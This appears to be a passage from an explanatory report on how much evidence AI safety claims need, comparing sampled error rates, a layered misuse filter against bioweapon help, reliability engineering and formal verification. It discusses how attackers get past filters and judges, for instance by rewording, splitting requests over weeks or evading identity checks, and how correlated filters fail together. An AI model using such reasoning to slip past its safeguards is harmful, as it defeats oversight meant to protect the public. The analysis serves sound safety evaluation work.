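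### A customer assistant with ten million queries

Suppose a shop's assistant answers ten million queries a year. A wrong answer costs $4 on average in refunds and staff time, and the shop can accept $200,000 a year in such costs. That allows 50,000 errors, or a rate of 0.5%.

The shop draws queries at random from its own traffic, and staff check the answers. With 3 errors in 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, or about $25,000 to $350,000 a year, which is too wide to show whether the assistant is within budget. With 30 errors in 10,000, it runs from 0.20% to 0.43%, or about $80,000 to $170,000, so the assistant is within budget. At a minute per answer, the larger check takes 167 hours, and the shop would have to repeat it if the model or the traffic changed.

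A set-based claim about the assistant's answers would add little here, because even a proof that ruled out every error in 5% of the traffic would lower the expected harm from errors by only about 5%.

However, the average cost can hide rare, very expensive errors. Suppose the assistant can issue refunds, and one query in a million leads it to approve a $50,000 refund. That would happen about ten times a year and cost $500,000, but a sample of 10,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including such a query. If the sample contains none, the 95% upper bound is still 3,000 such refunds a year, or $150 million.

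The shop can limit its losses by adding a rule in ordinary code that sends any refund above $100 to a person. The same 3,000 errors could then cost at most $300,000. The rule holds for every prompt because it checks the amount rather than the conversation. This part of the system therefore has set-based coverage, even though nobody can prove anything comparable about the model.

### A filter against catastrophic misuse

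When a filter has to stop a chatbot from helping someone build a biological weapon, the attacker chooses the wording, can retry, and needs only one useful answer. Certified regions of about two replaced tokens are far too small to cover the possible rewordings, and a low failure rate on sampled prompts doesn't limit how often prompts chosen by an attacker succeed.

A developer could combine several kinds of evidence:

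1. Erase-and-check covers every ending of up to 20 tokens added to a request that the filter recognizes.
2. Experts make 3,000 independent attempts to get past the whole system, using any method they like, and none succeeds. The success rate for attempts like theirs is then at most 0.1%.
3. The service closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, and identity checks limit each person to five accounts, so nobody gets more than 100 attempts.

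If real attackers are no better than the experts, one attacker's chance of success is at most 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%. The bound on the chance that at least one of 50 attackers succeeds is 99.3%, which is useless. The true chance may be far lower, but the evidence doesn't show it. To lower that bound to 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be at most 2 in a million, and demonstrating that would take about 1.5 million failed expert attempts. At ten minutes each, that is 250,000 hours of work.

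A second filter, which checks the chatbot's responses, would help. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that if two components fail independently, each at a rate of 1/n, they fail together at a rate of only 1/n². Two independent filters that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss only one attack in 10,000.

But independence is hard to justify. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. Suppose a tenth of attacks are difficult for both filters, and each filter misses 9.1% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Each filter still misses 1% of attacks overall, but 0.083% get past both,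 about eight times the rate independence would predict. An attacker who uses only difficult attacks gets past both filters 0.83% of the time.

The combined case leaves a lot unproved. The experts may not have thought of the method that works, or an attacker may split the request into several harmless-looking messages over weeks. The judge may fail to recognize a dangerous answer, and people may get around the identity checks. Only the erase-and-check guarantee holds against every attacker, but it covers just one way of disguising a request.

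### Very low failure rates in reliability engineering

Aviation faced the same problem decades ago. Regulators commonly require civil aircraft to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive.

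They asked what a test without failures shows about future use. For someone with no prior reason to trust or distrust a program, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

**t₀ / (t₀ + t).**

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without one. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. For a 99% chance, the system has to run without failure in testing for 99 times as long as it will be used. The confidence bound at the start of this section gave a ratio of 300 instead of 99, and Littlewood and Strigini say the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten.

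Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. If a flight computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. Testing 10,000 computers at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

Language models are easier to test in this respect because a developer can run many copies at once. If 10,000 copies each answer a query every ten seconds, they answer 3 billion queries in about five weeks. Butler and Finelli allowed for a similar exception. A system that receives one input a month in use, but that testers can run ten times a second, would need only 16 days of testing.

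Faster testing makes other doubts more important. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) ask whether the test setup and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. For a chatbot, that program is the judge. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response in a million, 3 billion responses produce 3,000 false alarms. People could review those, but they could not check the remaining responses for failures the judge missed.

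A good track record is not enough either. If a development method has met its target n times out of n, and there is no other reason to trust it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, that chance is about 92%, provided the next model is similar to the earlier ones.

According to a NASA web page curated by Butler, developers of life-critical systems have to use formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) because nobody can measure such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini were more cautious, because a proof can contain mistakes and applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

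They also noted that proofs and careful engineering support the claim that a program has no faults at all, while testing supports the claim that its failure rate is below some number. If a developer is 90% sure that a program never fails, there is at least a 90% chance of no failures however often people use it. A program that fails once in 10,000 uses also has about a 90% chance of no failures in 1,000 uses, but in 100,000 uses that chance is below 0.01%. So when a system runs for a long time, even an uncertain set-based claim can be more useful than a low sampled failure rate.

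### How much proof to demand

Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of the most dangerous AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their proposal, "Guaranteed Safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both.

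The proposal's case against relying on tests alone is strongest where there are attackers. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. As an alternative to a yes-or-no proof, the proposal also accepts a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases.

A sample-based claim already includes a rough model of the world, the input distribution D, and a rough specification, the judge J. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (everything people might want, in every context). A chatbot that judges responses by written instructions is at level 2.

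Moving up the scale is hard for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule against "harmful" advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. They suggest that a rule against advice the model "believes" is harmful would avoid the first problem, but it would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

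Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people is much harder still. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

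Another objection, from Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that using a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics. A world model can be reliable without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it can be right without predicting the exact temperature. The original proposal also addresses scale by having the verifier check each output instead of the AI model's weights, so the AI model can remain a black box.

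These answers work best for narrow controls. A reader commenting on Dickson's article objects that the proposals include checks much simpler than simulating a human body, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. A program can check that a sequence matches nothing on a list of pathogens, but it can't check that the sequence is harmless. Such a control would also help in the misuse case, because it would work regardless of what the chatbot wrote. It would cover only the listed pathogens and the machines that have the control. For a chatbot's advice in general, the critics are right that nobody has a specification precise enough for a proof.

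Under the weakest guarantee that the proposal accepts, an estimate that is still converging can miss whole groups of failures, so nobody can rely on its value at any given moment. The co-author acknowledges this problem, which also occurs in importance sampling. Against an attacker, this guarantee offers no more protection than an ordinary estimate.

Other researchers see statistical evidence as the only realistic option for large models. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023), Huang, Ruan and colleagues expected methods that analyze a model's parameters to work poorly at this scale and recommended studying models from the outside. Chaudhary and colleagues call statistical certificates the strongest guarantees attainable (see the third section).

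How much assurance a risk requires is a separate question from how much testers can get. A sampled rate is enough for the customer assistant but not for the misuse filter, and no proof is available for the filter. In such cases, Littlewood and Strigini see three options: deploy the system with limited confidence, don't deploy it, or openly accept a less strict requirement. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and think technical evidence shouldn't be stretched to settle it.

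### What standards and official evaluators ask for

Official guidance has so far concentrated on how to run tests well. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, check that they have enough test items, and compare automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

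The guide mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't give an acceptable failure rate for the customer assistant or a way to assess the misuse filter.

According to a footnote in the guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to have external validity, meaning that results carry over from the test to real conditions. Sampled rates and proofs both need external validity.

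NIST's February 2026 report on statistical models offers the clearest official support for a sample-based claim. In it, NIST asks evaluators to state whether a score describes a fixed set of questions or a wider population of similar ones. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. This guidance concerns accuracy on benchmark-like questions, not safety under attack. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST sought comments on another draft guide until the end of March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

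Older safety standards are more explicit about failure rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its top safety level, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Some developers already use sample-based evidence. OpenAI replays conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and Chaudhary and colleagues cite Amazon as having adopted statistical certification. But developers' safety policies can also set thresholds based on dangerous capabilities. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, a model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities. Such a level can show that a model needs stronger safeguards, but not how often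 those safeguards may fail.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set that number with a risk curve, which gives the highest acceptable yearly frequency for harms of each size. A regulator could compare the customer assistant's error rate directly with such a curve. The developer of the misuse filter would first have to estimate how many attackers there are and how skilled they are, which neither a benchmark nor a certified radius measures.
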